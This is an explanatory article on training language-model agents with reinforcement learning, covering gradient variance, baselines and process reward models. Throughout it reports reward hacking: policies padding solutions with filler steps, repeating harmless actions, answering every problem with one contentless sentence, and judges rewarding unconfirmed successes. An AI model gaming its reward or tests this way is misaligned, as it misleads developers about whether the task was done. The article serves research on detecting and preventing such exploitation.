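# Reward hacking and gradient noise from step-level rewards in training language-model agents

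## How language-model agents are trained and where step scores come from

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out a task by issuing a command, reading the result and issuing the next command until the task ends. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the choices behind the better attempts more probable. Most training environments return a single reward at the end, based on how well the attempt went. This gives little help in finding which of fifteen or fifty actions mattered, so many training schemes add a second model, called a process reward model (PRM) or step scorer, to rate each step. Two recurring complaints about step scorers are that agents learn to raise the score without doing the task and that very fine-grained scores make training noisy.

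### A shopping task in steps and tokens

The example throughout is a simulated web store from *WebShop* (2022). Yao, Chen and colleagues filled it with 1.18 million real products and collected 12,087 written shopping requests. Researchers still use it, for example in *Model What Matters* (2026), which allows an agent at most 15 steps per purchase. One request asks for a black-and-blue sneaker that is good in the rain, with puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars. The agent types a search, opens a product from the results, picks a colour, perhaps reads the description and goes back, and then clicks "Buy".

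Only that last click produces a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The reward is the share of the requested conditions that the product meets, multiplied by a factor that drops when the product is of the wrong type. The sneaker request has four conditions: waterproof, soft sole, colour and price. The right shoe in the wrong colour earns ¾. Yao and colleagues count a purchase as a success only when the reward is exactly 1.

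A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, from the request to the purchase. A *step* is one output of the agent followed by the page that the store returns. The output usually contains some written reasoning as well as the command, and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as a single action. The language model produces each output one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes two nested decision problems, one over steps, which it calls "turns", and one over the tokens inside a step. A reward for the whole trajectory is an *outcome reward*, and rewards at many points along the way are *dense*.

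Much of the research on step scorers concerns mathematics, where a step is a line or passage in one written solution, with no reply from an environment between steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalises training on single responses as a decision problem that ends after one action. The lengths also differ. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) collects figures that put a written solution at about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, while agents in one software-engineering setup averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A result about mathematics may carry over to shopping agents, but this needs to be tested.

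### From outcomes to an update

The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next output. Most current methods improve it with some form of the policy gradient:

$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $s_t$ for everything the agent has seen so far and $a_t$ for what it did next. Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ makes that choice more probable. The *advantage* $A_t$ measures how much better the choice was than the policy's average in the same situation. The update makes the choice more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The sum runs over all the units in the trajectory.

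Those units can be steps or tokens. The log-probability of a step is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the formula is the same either way if all the tokens in a step share one advantage. *Granularity* is the size of the smallest unit that gets its own advantage.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows why the formula doesn't include the store. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the model's weights. Training therefore requires the agent to make attempts in the store, but doesn't require a model of how the store works.

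The training algorithm cannot compute the exact average over all possible trajectories, so it estimates that average from a batch of attempts. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls the gradient "easy to write down, but hard to estimate with low variance". *Gradient variance* is how much the computed update changes from one random batch to another. It arises because models sample their text at random, and it is larger when batches are small, as they often are, or when rewards are only 0 or 1, since these vary more than graded rewards.

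The oldest way to reduce noise in the gradient estimate is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the reward. Suppose a policy chooses between a blue button and a black button, picking each half the time. Blue earns 1 and black earns 0. A single weight sets the log-odds of blue, so the gradient of the log-probability is +½ for blue and −½ for black. With raw rewards, the update from a single attempt is ½ for blue and 0 for black, for an average of ¼. With a baseline of ½, blue gives ½ × ½ = ¼ and black gives (−½) × (−½) = ¼, so the average stays the same and the updates no longer vary.

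Real tasks never come out that clean, but the unchanged average is general:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]=b\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Probabilities always add up to one, so an equal push on every action cancels out, provided the baseline does not depend on the particular output it is used to score. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) states this condition in its version of the proof.

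Group-relative methods take the baseline from other attempts at the same task. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for written mathematics. It samples a group of outputs for one question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, compares each reward with the mean of the *other* rewards and does not divide. Suppose the agent tries to buy the sneaker four times, with success counting as 1 and anything less as 0:

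| What the agent did | Outcome | GRPO advantage of every step | RLOO advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good search, right shoe, right colour, buy | 1 | +1 | +⅔ |
| Same search, right shoe, wrong colour, buy | 0 | −1 | −⅔ |
| Vague search, buy the first result | 0 | −1 | −⅔ |
| Good search, open a sandal, go back, right shoe, right colour, buy | 1 | +1 | +⅔ |

The group's mean and standard deviation are both ½, so a success gets (1 − ½)/½ = +1 and a failure gets −1. (Software that uses the sample formula for the standard deviation gets ±0.87.) Without the division, GRPO's figures would be ±½, three quarters of RLOO's. Han and Hu show that for a group of size $G$, GRPO's undivided figures are always $(G-1)/G$ times RLOO's, a factor that in practice is absorbed into the learning rate. GRPO's mean strictly breaks the condition on baselines, because it includes the reward it is subtracted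 from, but this does no harm. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes how much weight each task gets relative to the others.

Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. The first and second attempts open with the same search, but training discourages it in one and encourages it in the other. The detour to the sandal gets full credit. Zhang makes the same complaint about agents, where one wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. These errors add noise, but they average out over many groups because good searches appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. When all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each step or token contributed.

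Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older standard method, trains a second network, called a *critic*, to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. The advantage compares what happened with this prediction, so different tokens can get different credit even from a single final reward. The critic is about as large as the policy, which *DeepSeekMath* gives as one reason for not using one. The paper adds that when the reward arrives only at the last token, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

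### Where step scores come from

Training with step scores uses the same formula with different numbers. In the step-level variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, again for mathematics, a PRM scores each step of each solution. The algorithm rescales the scores across the whole group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the rescaled scores from its own step to the end of the solution.

The most direct source of step scores is human labelling. In PRM800K, a dataset of mathematics solutions, people gave individual steps labels such as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a scorer learns to predict those labels. This labelling is slow and expensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues say that, for agents, handcrafted step labels are also biased and open to reward hacking.

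A step can be scored without annotators by having an agent continue from that point several times and recording how often it succeeds. Math-Shepherd made this method standard for mathematics, and *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) applied it to WebShop. A fixed copy of the agent finished the purchase five times from each step, and the average of the five final rewards became the step's score. If the true chance of success after a step is 60%, an estimate from five pass-or-fail continuations has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Some schemes are coarser still and give a step full marks if *any* continuation succeeds. With five continuations, a step with a 20% chance of success would get full marks about two-thirds of the time.

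The method also has to return the environment to the middle of a task. That is easy in WebShop, where the same clicks always lead to the same pages, but hard on a live website. Choudhury avoids the restart by running the policy many times on each task and pooling the trajectories that pass through the same situation and action. Liu, Wang and colleagues object to methods that depend on such overlap, because two attempts at an open-ended language task rarely reach the same situation. In *AgentPRM*, which is separate from Choudhury's framework of the same name, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) train the scorer so that its estimate at one step agrees with its estimates at later steps and with the final outcome, which takes fewer samples.

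A third source of step scores is a language model acting as judge. A developer describes the task and the criteria in a prompt and asks the model for a rating. This requires no training data, but Liu, Wang and colleagues call such ratings noisy and inconsistent across domains. Reports on their quality conflict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says judges tend to do worse than purpose-built reward models on standard tests. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that models that write out a critique typically beat score-only models in some reasoning tasks. The second comparison holds the underlying language model fixed, which may explain part of the disagreement.

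*Implicit* rewards are computed from two versions of the same language model, one of which has been trained further to prefer successful trajectories to failed ones. An action's reward is based on the ratio of the probabilities that the two versions assign to it, and is positive when the further-trained version assigns the higher one. Developers don't need to label steps or sample continuations. Because language models assign a probability to every token, developers can compute the reward for each token or for a whole step.

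Liu, Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of step score: labels of *correctness*, which record whether a step is right in itself, and labels of *value*, which record how likely it is to lead to a right answer. Human marks usually measure correctness and success rates usually measure value, while a judge can be asked for either. In mathematics the two often agree, but a valid line of algebra may not help solve the problem, and a solution with a mistake in it can still end at the right answer.

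For agents, the correctness of a step is often hard to define. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website but loses almost nothing, because it can press "back". They also describe an agent that has to leave the page it wants to comment on in order to log in, so a click that leads away from the goal is necessary. They conclude that a scorer for agents should estimate both the chance of eventual success, which they call *promise*, and the change in that chance, which they call *progress*. Progress is the same quantity as the advantage. Suppose a good search raises the shopping agent's chance of success from 40% to 60%, and later a pointless look at a description lowers it from 90% to 85%. The pointless look has the higher promise, 85% against 60%, but its progress is −5 points, compared with +20 for the search.

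The value of a step also depends on the agent that continues from it. A step that makes the task easy for a strong agent to finish may be worth little to a weak one, so a scorer trained on an earlier policy's continuations estimates step values for that policy rather than the current one.

### A wrong target and a noisy estimate

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the intended task. When a step scorer supplies the reward, the update follows the gradient of the expected *score*, even where it differs from the gradient of expected *success* that the developer wanted. Choudhury says this happens when the policy drifts away from the kind of trajectories the scorer was trained on, or when the scorer was trained on too few of them.

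Reward hacking is therefore a form of bias, in which the policy optimizes the wrong target, while gradient variance is noise in the estimate of the gradient for any target, right or wrong. The two need different remedies. Using four times as many independent trajectories in a batch cuts the variance of the update to a quarter, but it does not change the gap between score and success, so the policy moves more steadily toward the wrong target.

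This difference also explains why a bad PRM is more dangerous than a bad critic. A critic used only as a baseline can predict badly and make the update noisier, but the update still optimizes the task reward on average, as with any baseline. A PRM's output counts as reward, so its errors change the objective. Noise in the PRM's training labels can also become bias. Five continuations give only a rough estimate of a step's value, and if the PRM fits the random errors in those estimates, its own errors stay the same from batch to batch and the policy can learn to exploit them.

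Researchers disagree about which of these problems does the damage and where it starts. Some argue that agents will exploit any learned step scorer, given enough training against it. Others blame the way training adds up the step scores, and argue that the same scores would do less harm under a different rule for combining them. A third group thinks the main problem is noise, because very fine-grained step signals, especially those for single tokens, add more noise than information. Others disagree, and think finer-grained credit helps if it is estimated well.

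## The view that agents will exploit any learned step scorer

The argument against trusting any learned step scorer is that, as training continues, the policy eventually produces trajectories unlike those the scorer was trained on. If this is right, a better scorer delays reward hacking but does not prevent it.

### How training finds a scorer's errors

In the web store example, suppose that agents in the scorer's training data succeeded more often when they read the product description before buying. The scorer learns to give a high score to opening the description, which is reasonable for those agents. Training then makes the new policy open descriptions more often. Soon it opens the same one twice, then five times, and gets a high score each time. No agent in the training data did this, so the scorer couldn't learn that the fifth visit is worthless.

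Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate two causes of such failures. The simpler cause is selection on noise. Let the score be $S = X + Z$, where $X$ is the true value of an output and $Z$ is an independent error that averages zero. If both follow a bell curve, the true value to expect behind a score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid S=s]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

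When the errors vary as much as the true values do, only half of any gain in score is a gain in true value. The scorer in this example is right on average, but the highest-scoring outputs tend to have positive errors, and training reinforces these outputs.

Noise of this kind makes the real gain smaller than the measured one, but it cannot turn a gain into a loss, because the expected true value still rises with the score. When performance falls while the score climbs, Gao and colleagues mainly blame drift, in which the policy's outputs leave the range that the scorer learned from and the link between score and quality weakens. Their example is a scorer trained only on cases where longer answers were better, which keeps rewarding length far past the point where it helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a more obvious case, in which a scorer of whole responses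 gave higher scores to those containing apologies. The policy apologised persistently, its reward rose, and the training run collapsed.

The 2022 experiments measured the rise and fall on single responses to written instructions, with one score per response. Human verdicts are expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model play the part of the humans. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts and then optimized policies against the small scorers. The large model's score, which counted as the truth, first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed

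$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The predicted true reward returns to its starting level at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance and falls below it beyond that. Larger scorers had a smaller $\beta$ and therefore a later and higher peak. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy from moving as far but did not raise the true reward at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

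More training data also helped, though they found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one, again for scorers of whole responses. With $M$ comparisons in the scorer's training data and a limit $K$ on the policy's KL divergence, the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The logarithm comes from a simple selection problem. In the model, a scorer has information only about responses in its data, and $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a bell curve grows only as $\sqrt{2\log n}$. The model assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others. Real scorers don't need this assumption, yet the rule closely fitted experiments with real language models. It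 implies steeply diminishing returns, since doubling the attainable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

Some researchers go further and call exploitation unavoidable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that any score reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score, and strong optimization finds whichever is easier to produce. Aouad and colleagues cite a theorem by Skalse and colleagues with a similar implication. Apart from trivial cases, a substitute reward is safe from hacking only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward, and a learned scorer is unlikely to meet that standard. But the theorem only addresses whether an exploit exists, so experiments are needed to determine whether training reaches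 it within a run of ordinary length.

Scoring every step gives training more chances to find an action that the scorer overrates. Suppose a scorer badly overrates 2% of what the shopping agent might do, and these errors fall independently. A 15-step trajectory then has a probability of $1-0.98^{15}$, or about 26%, of containing at least one overrated step. If each step has its own advantage, training also reinforces the overrated step directly, without the rest of the trajectory diluting the effect. This precise credit is the main attraction of step scores, but it reinforces an exploit as efficiently as a good search. The agent's earlier steps also determine which situations it meets later, so training can steer it toward situations that the scorer misjudges.

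In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) saw a similar difference in mathematics. With scorers that marked individual steps, the policy reached a perfect training reward within 50 to 100 updates, while training with a scorer that judged only the whole solution ran smoothly to about update 400 and then collapsed too. In one pattern, the policy appended a problem that was already solved. In another, it split simple operations into extra steps, and solutions grew from 19 steps to 39. Padding raises the reward whenever the reward includes the share of steps marked correct, as one of their formulas does. For example, a 19-step solution with two bad steps has 89% of its steps correct, and adding twenty trivial steps raises that to 95%.

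In the same work, Rahman and colleagues closed these loopholes with format rules that allowed one answer, one boxed result and no text afterwards. Training on a scorer's verdicts then brought average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 47.4%, against 43.9% for training on the true answers. Although the scorer wrote out a check of every step, the reward used only its final verdict on the solution. The result therefore counts against the claim that training ruins every learned scorer, but provides little evidence about credit for separate steps.

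### DeepSeek's decision against process reward models

The best-known rejection of step scorers came in January 2025 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had published a step-level version of GRPO a year earlier. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning on outcomes alone. In a section on unsuccessful attempts, it gives three reasons for dropping PRMs. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, a step's correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates training.

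The company also distrusted other learned scorers. For reasoning tasks, it used no learned reward model for either steps or outcomes, and relied on rules that checked the answer or ran the code. It did use a learned scorer for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in its final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

*DeepSeek-R1* became a standard reference for the case against PRMs, but it offers little evidence. It discusses them in one paragraph without measurements, and to support the claim that hacking is inevitable, it cites Gao and colleagues, who studied scorers of whole responses. It also acknowledges that PRMs are good at choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, and that DeepSeek's failures with them do not show the approach cannot work. It mainly concludes that the benefits in DeepSeek's experiments were too small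 to justify the extra computation.

### Gains and decline in a household game

A month later, Choudhury published measurements for an agent in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. A typical task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The agent types commands such as "go to shelf 1" and can take at most 30 actions.

The policy and the scorer both started from Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the current policy played many games, the scorer learned from the pooled results, and the policy then trained against the scorer. During this training, the policy wrote alternative outputs for the same situation, the scorer ranked them, and the update made the better one more probable. The final result of a game affected the policy only through the scorer. A penalty kept the policy close to the previous round's policy rather than the original one,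 because the scorer had learned from the previous round's games and would become less accurate as the policy moved away from that round's policy.

Success on 134 unseen games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. These are large gains from a learned step scorer in a task where the agent takes real steps in a real environment. GPT-4o, a much larger model, reached 65.7% with the same instructions and no training. Within each round, however, success climbed and then levelled off. Choudhury attributes the plateau to the policy exploiting the scorer outside the range of its training data. Success improved again only with a scorer trained on fresh games.

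In a separate run that continued past the plateau, using a scorer trained on 10,000 trajectories, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 updates while the process reward on validation data kept rising. On a test set of 134 games, that drop would be about 16 games, more than chance would usually produce. Selection on bell-shaped noise could explain a plateau but not this decline. The run is the clearest demonstration in agent training that a step score can rise while success falls, and it matches the pattern Gao and colleagues found for single responses.

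Checking the success rate exposed the problem here, but such checks are difficult to scale, so Choudhury looked for a warning sign that didn't require them. He trained several scorers on different parts of the data and watched for disagreement, but their scores all rose together. A likely reason is that all the data came from the same earlier policy, so no scorer had seen the behaviour that the new policy was drifting toward. Using different samples can cancel out random errors, but it can't make up for behaviour missing from all of them.

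Choudhury's paper doesn't show whether more data would have prevented the decline. Choudhury announces a comparison between scorers trained on 10,000 and on 70,000 trajectories but includes a curve only for 10,000, which shows the decline. The 70,000 figure appears in a different test, which found that two ways of training the scorer work about equally well. The paper also gives 10,000 in some places and 70,000 in others for its main results, so readers can't tell how much data produced the rise to 88.1%. If the rule from Aouad and colleagues for comparisons of single responses also held for trajectories, seven times the data would raise the attainable gain by only about 10%, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't report that experiment.

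Another run with 10,000 trajectories had a different problem. Its success rate fell from 64% to 32% near the start of training and then recovered. Choudhury attributes the drop to noise in the scorer, and the timing supports this, because drift causes damage late, once the policy has changed a lot. The early drop suggests that the scorer misjudged situations well within its own training data because it had too few games from which to estimate their value.

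### Scorers as the only reward in mathematics

The most extreme failures come from single written solutions in mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students. The only reward was a PRM's score for the solution. One run used a Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of eventual success, and took its score at the last step. The other used a Qwen PRM, which looks for the first mistake, and took the lowest score of any step.

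With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never passed 3–4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's summary cites rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the paper reports rewards that high only for the Qwen run.

The two policies exploited their scorers in opposite ways. Under the Skywork scorer, the policy wrote elaborate reasoning that looked like mathematics but was wrong. Under the Qwen scorer, it answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence makes no claims, so a scorer that checks for mistakes finds none. The lowest-step rule, which some researchers propose as a remedy for adding up step scores, did not prevent this collapse.

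Tiwari and colleagues then asked how much of the gain under the Skywork scorer came from style. They took the trained policy's solutions to the following year's competition problems and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. If the scorer were responding to the reasoning, its scores should have stayed the same.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
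| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the total gain of 0.395, or 43%. The other 57% may reflect features that rewording doesn't change, such as the number of steps or the kind of mathematics a solution uses. This remainder is not evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy stayed near zero during training.

Ordinary testing would not have predicted this. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded existing solutions that no policy had optimized, the score from a larger Skywork scorer changed by only 0.02 on average. The scorers differ in size, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the argument from drift, which is that a scorer can seem insensitive to style on normal text and still overrate particular styles that training then finds. Tiwari and colleagues also used gradients to search for strings of tokens that raise the scores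 of flawed solutions, and scorers varied widely in how susceptible they were to such strings.

The failure might be less severe in other setups, because this policy solved almost none of the problems at any point and so produced few correct solutions for any reward to reinforce. With a reward for correct answers, nearly every group of attempts would have scored all zeros and provided no training signal. With the learned scorer, the policy could raise its reward by exploiting the scorer but had almost no way to raise it by solving more problems. A policy that already solved half the problems could have raised its reward either way.

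*PRPO* (2026) also reports early collapse in policies trained on process rewards alone but offers a rival explanation, that fluctuating step rewards give the policy conflicting advantages. Fluctuation may explain some collapses, but it fits the Qwen run poorly, because that policy settled on a single sentence that earned the maximum reward every time.

Adding a reward for the right answer does not automatically remove the incentive to exploit step rewards. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, examined a dataset of about 84,000 written solutions to 5,750 exam questions from many subjects. Each line of reasoning is labeled +1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor. They added these labels to the reward for a correct final answer and looked for the solution with the highest total on each question. Long,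 plausible reasoning that ended in a wrong answer could have the highest total. For example, a correct solution with five good lines earns 5 for its reasoning and 1 for its answer, for a total of 6, while a wrong solution with ten good lines and two poor ones earns 8.

In the dataset, 3.2% of solutions were wrong but reached the top score for their question, and 7.4% were correct and reached it, so roughly three in ten top-scoring solutions were wrong. Another 44.8% were correct but scored below the top. This larger figure is weaker evidence of hacking, because some of these solutions may have scored below only longer correct ones. Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy, so they show that a policy would gain by writing wrong solutions that score highly, but not that training would lead it to do so.

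### Agents trained on learned judges

Most tests of exploitation thus make the scorer the only source of reward, and most concern written mathematics. Choudhury's runs also use the scorer as the only source of reward, but they don't concern written mathematics. Acting in an environment could make exploitation harder or easier. A shopping agent that types one reassuring sentence buys nothing and sees the same page again, so exploits with so little content may be harder to sustain. But an agent can also repeat harmless actions until it reaches the step limit, and a scorer may give this repetition the high scores meant for diligent work.

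Other evidence from agents concerns learned judges that give one verdict on a whole trajectory. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports on agents trained to operate desktop software, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Each training trajectory was also scored by the fixed rules of OSWorld, a standard test for such agents. The table gives the changes over 75 updates, in percentage points, averaged over three applications.

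| Judge | Rise in success according to the judge | Rise in success according to the rules | Rise that the rules did not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

A blanket claim about learned scorers misses that exploitation varied almost ninefold between judges under the same conditions. Resistance to exploitation was also not enough for good training. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, yet its agents improved no more than those trained on CUAJudge. OS-Themis's pass rate started 16.9 points below that of the rules, so it must have withheld reward from many successful attempts.

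*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes agents that browse the web and operate graphical interfaces, and that were also trained partly on verdicts from language models. People who inspected the rewards by hand found no substantial signs of hacking. Checking by hand is less sensitive than getting a second verdict on every trajectory, and it can miss errors that convince people as well as models.

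The length of training matters for all such results. In ALFWorld, success began to fall after 400 updates, and the whole-solution scorer of Rahman and colleagues collapsed after the same number. *SeekJudge* used only 75, so its judge has not been tested over the amount of training at which those scorers failed. Updates differ in size between systems, so the comparison is approximate.

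## The view that the fault lies in how step scores are added up

Some researchers accept that step scorers make mistakes but put most of the blame on how the scores are added up. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its *return*, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 would shrink later rewards. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, note that developers commonly set $\gamma$ to 1 for language models, so a score fifty steps later counts in full toward a step's return.

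### How a sum rewards extra steps

Suppose a scorer rates each step in the web store by the chance that a competent agent would go on to buy the right sneaker. A good search gets 0.6, opening the right shoe 0.9, picking the colour 0.95 and the purchase 1, for a total of 3.45. If the agent also opens the description (0.85) and goes back (0.9) five times before it picks the colour, it still buys the right shoe within the 15-step limit, but its total rises to 12.2. Each round trip earns 1.75, which is more than the store's reward for a perfect purchase. Every score is accurate, so a more accurate scorer would not help.

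The problem comes from where zero falls on the scoring scale. An extra step raises the sum if all scores are positive, however poor the step, and lowers it if all scores are negative, which favors shorter trajectories. Adding a constant to every score can therefore change which trajectory has the highest total, even though the scorer's ranking of steps stays the same.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found this in written mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on a PRM's summed step scores plus a reward for the right answer. The policy learned to fill its solutions with tiny steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one solution, the useful opening steps scored 0.93 to 0.98 and the filler shown at the end only 0.12 to 0.20, yet the total reached 146.42. A right answer earned a reward of 5, less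 than forty filler steps at 0.13 each. Accuracy on the MATH test fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the data, while training on right answers alone raised it to 30.6%.

In that solution, the scorer ranked the filler far below the useful steps, but summing the scores still rewarded it. The scorer also contributed to the problem by giving high scores to pointless repetitions of a valid step. Rescaling the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the damage. Accuracy was 29.7% after the second pass and 12.4% after the fifth.

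Two repairs worked better. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so a good step gets zero and a poor one gets a negative reward. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. Most terms cancel when these rewards are summed, so a step's return from the scorer is its own score, however many steps follow. With both repairs, accuracy recovered from 11.2% to 31.4%, which is less than a point above training without any scorer.

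### Rewarding changes in value

Randløv and Alstrøm met the same problem in 1998, when they trained a simulated bicycle rider with a reward for driving toward a goal and no penalty for driving away from it. The rider learned to circle the starting point. Klassen's 2016 lecture on the standard remedy, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with small numbers. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move toward the goal also gets a bonus of 3, a move forward gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the rider can gain 1 point per round trip forever.

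The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds to the task reward only the change across each step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's example, a move forward now earns −1 + 3 and a move back −1 − 3. The round trip costs 2, as it did before anyone added a bonus. In the web store, opening the description earns −0.05 and going back earns +0.05, so five round trips add nothing. With $\gamma=1$, the bonuses over a whole trajectory of $T$ steps cancel in the same way:

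$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential at the end is zero, every trajectory for a given task has the same total bonus, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The bonus therefore cannot change which policy is best, even if the potential is badly wrong. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the environment, no other bonus that depends only on the step and the states just before and after it is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged.

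For policy-gradient training, the result follows from the baseline argument. From step $t$ onward, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, which depends on the agent's current state but not on its later actions. The potential therefore acts as a baseline, and a poor one adds only noise. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved a related result for algorithms that learn a table of action values. The bonus has the same effect on their updates as starting the table from the potential, so experience can correct a wrong potential just as it corrects wrong initial values.

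With full returns, potential-based shaping can speed up learning by reducing noise, but the average gradient is the same as with the outcome reward alone. If there is no outcome reward, all trajectories for a task earn the same total and the policy has nothing to learn. Potential-based shaping therefore could not have fixed Choudhury's household agent or the mathematics runs of Tiwari and colleagues, where the scorer supplied the whole reward.

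### Conditions of the theorem and learned potentials

In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) states that the guarantee requires the original task reward to stay in place and the potential to be bounded if tasks can run forever. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) extends the potential from single states to an agent's whole history before its next action, which suits language models. It also requires the bonus to use the same discount factor as the return.

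If the potential of the last page stays in the sum, an agent can earn more by stopping on a page that the scorer overrates. Grześ showed in 2017 that this can change what the agent learns. The usual solution is to set the potential to zero at every ending. A learned scorer will not do this by itself, so the developer has to set the value to zero explicitly.

A learned scorer also changes when developers retrain it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. Bahrpeyma adds that the cancellation works only if the same version of the potential scores a state on arrival and on departure. If the old scorer rates the shoe page 0.9 on arrival and the new one rates it 0.8 on departure, the agent keeps an uncancelled bonus of 0.1. Developers can avoid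 this by scoring each complete trajectory with one version.

Bahrpeyma also warns that when the potential depends on the learner's own changing weights, the 2012 theorem does not by itself guarantee that shaping preserves the original task. The baseline argument still holds within a batch if the scorer stays fixed while scoring it. But a critic trained on the shaped rewards has to predict a quantity that changes with each new version of the scorer.

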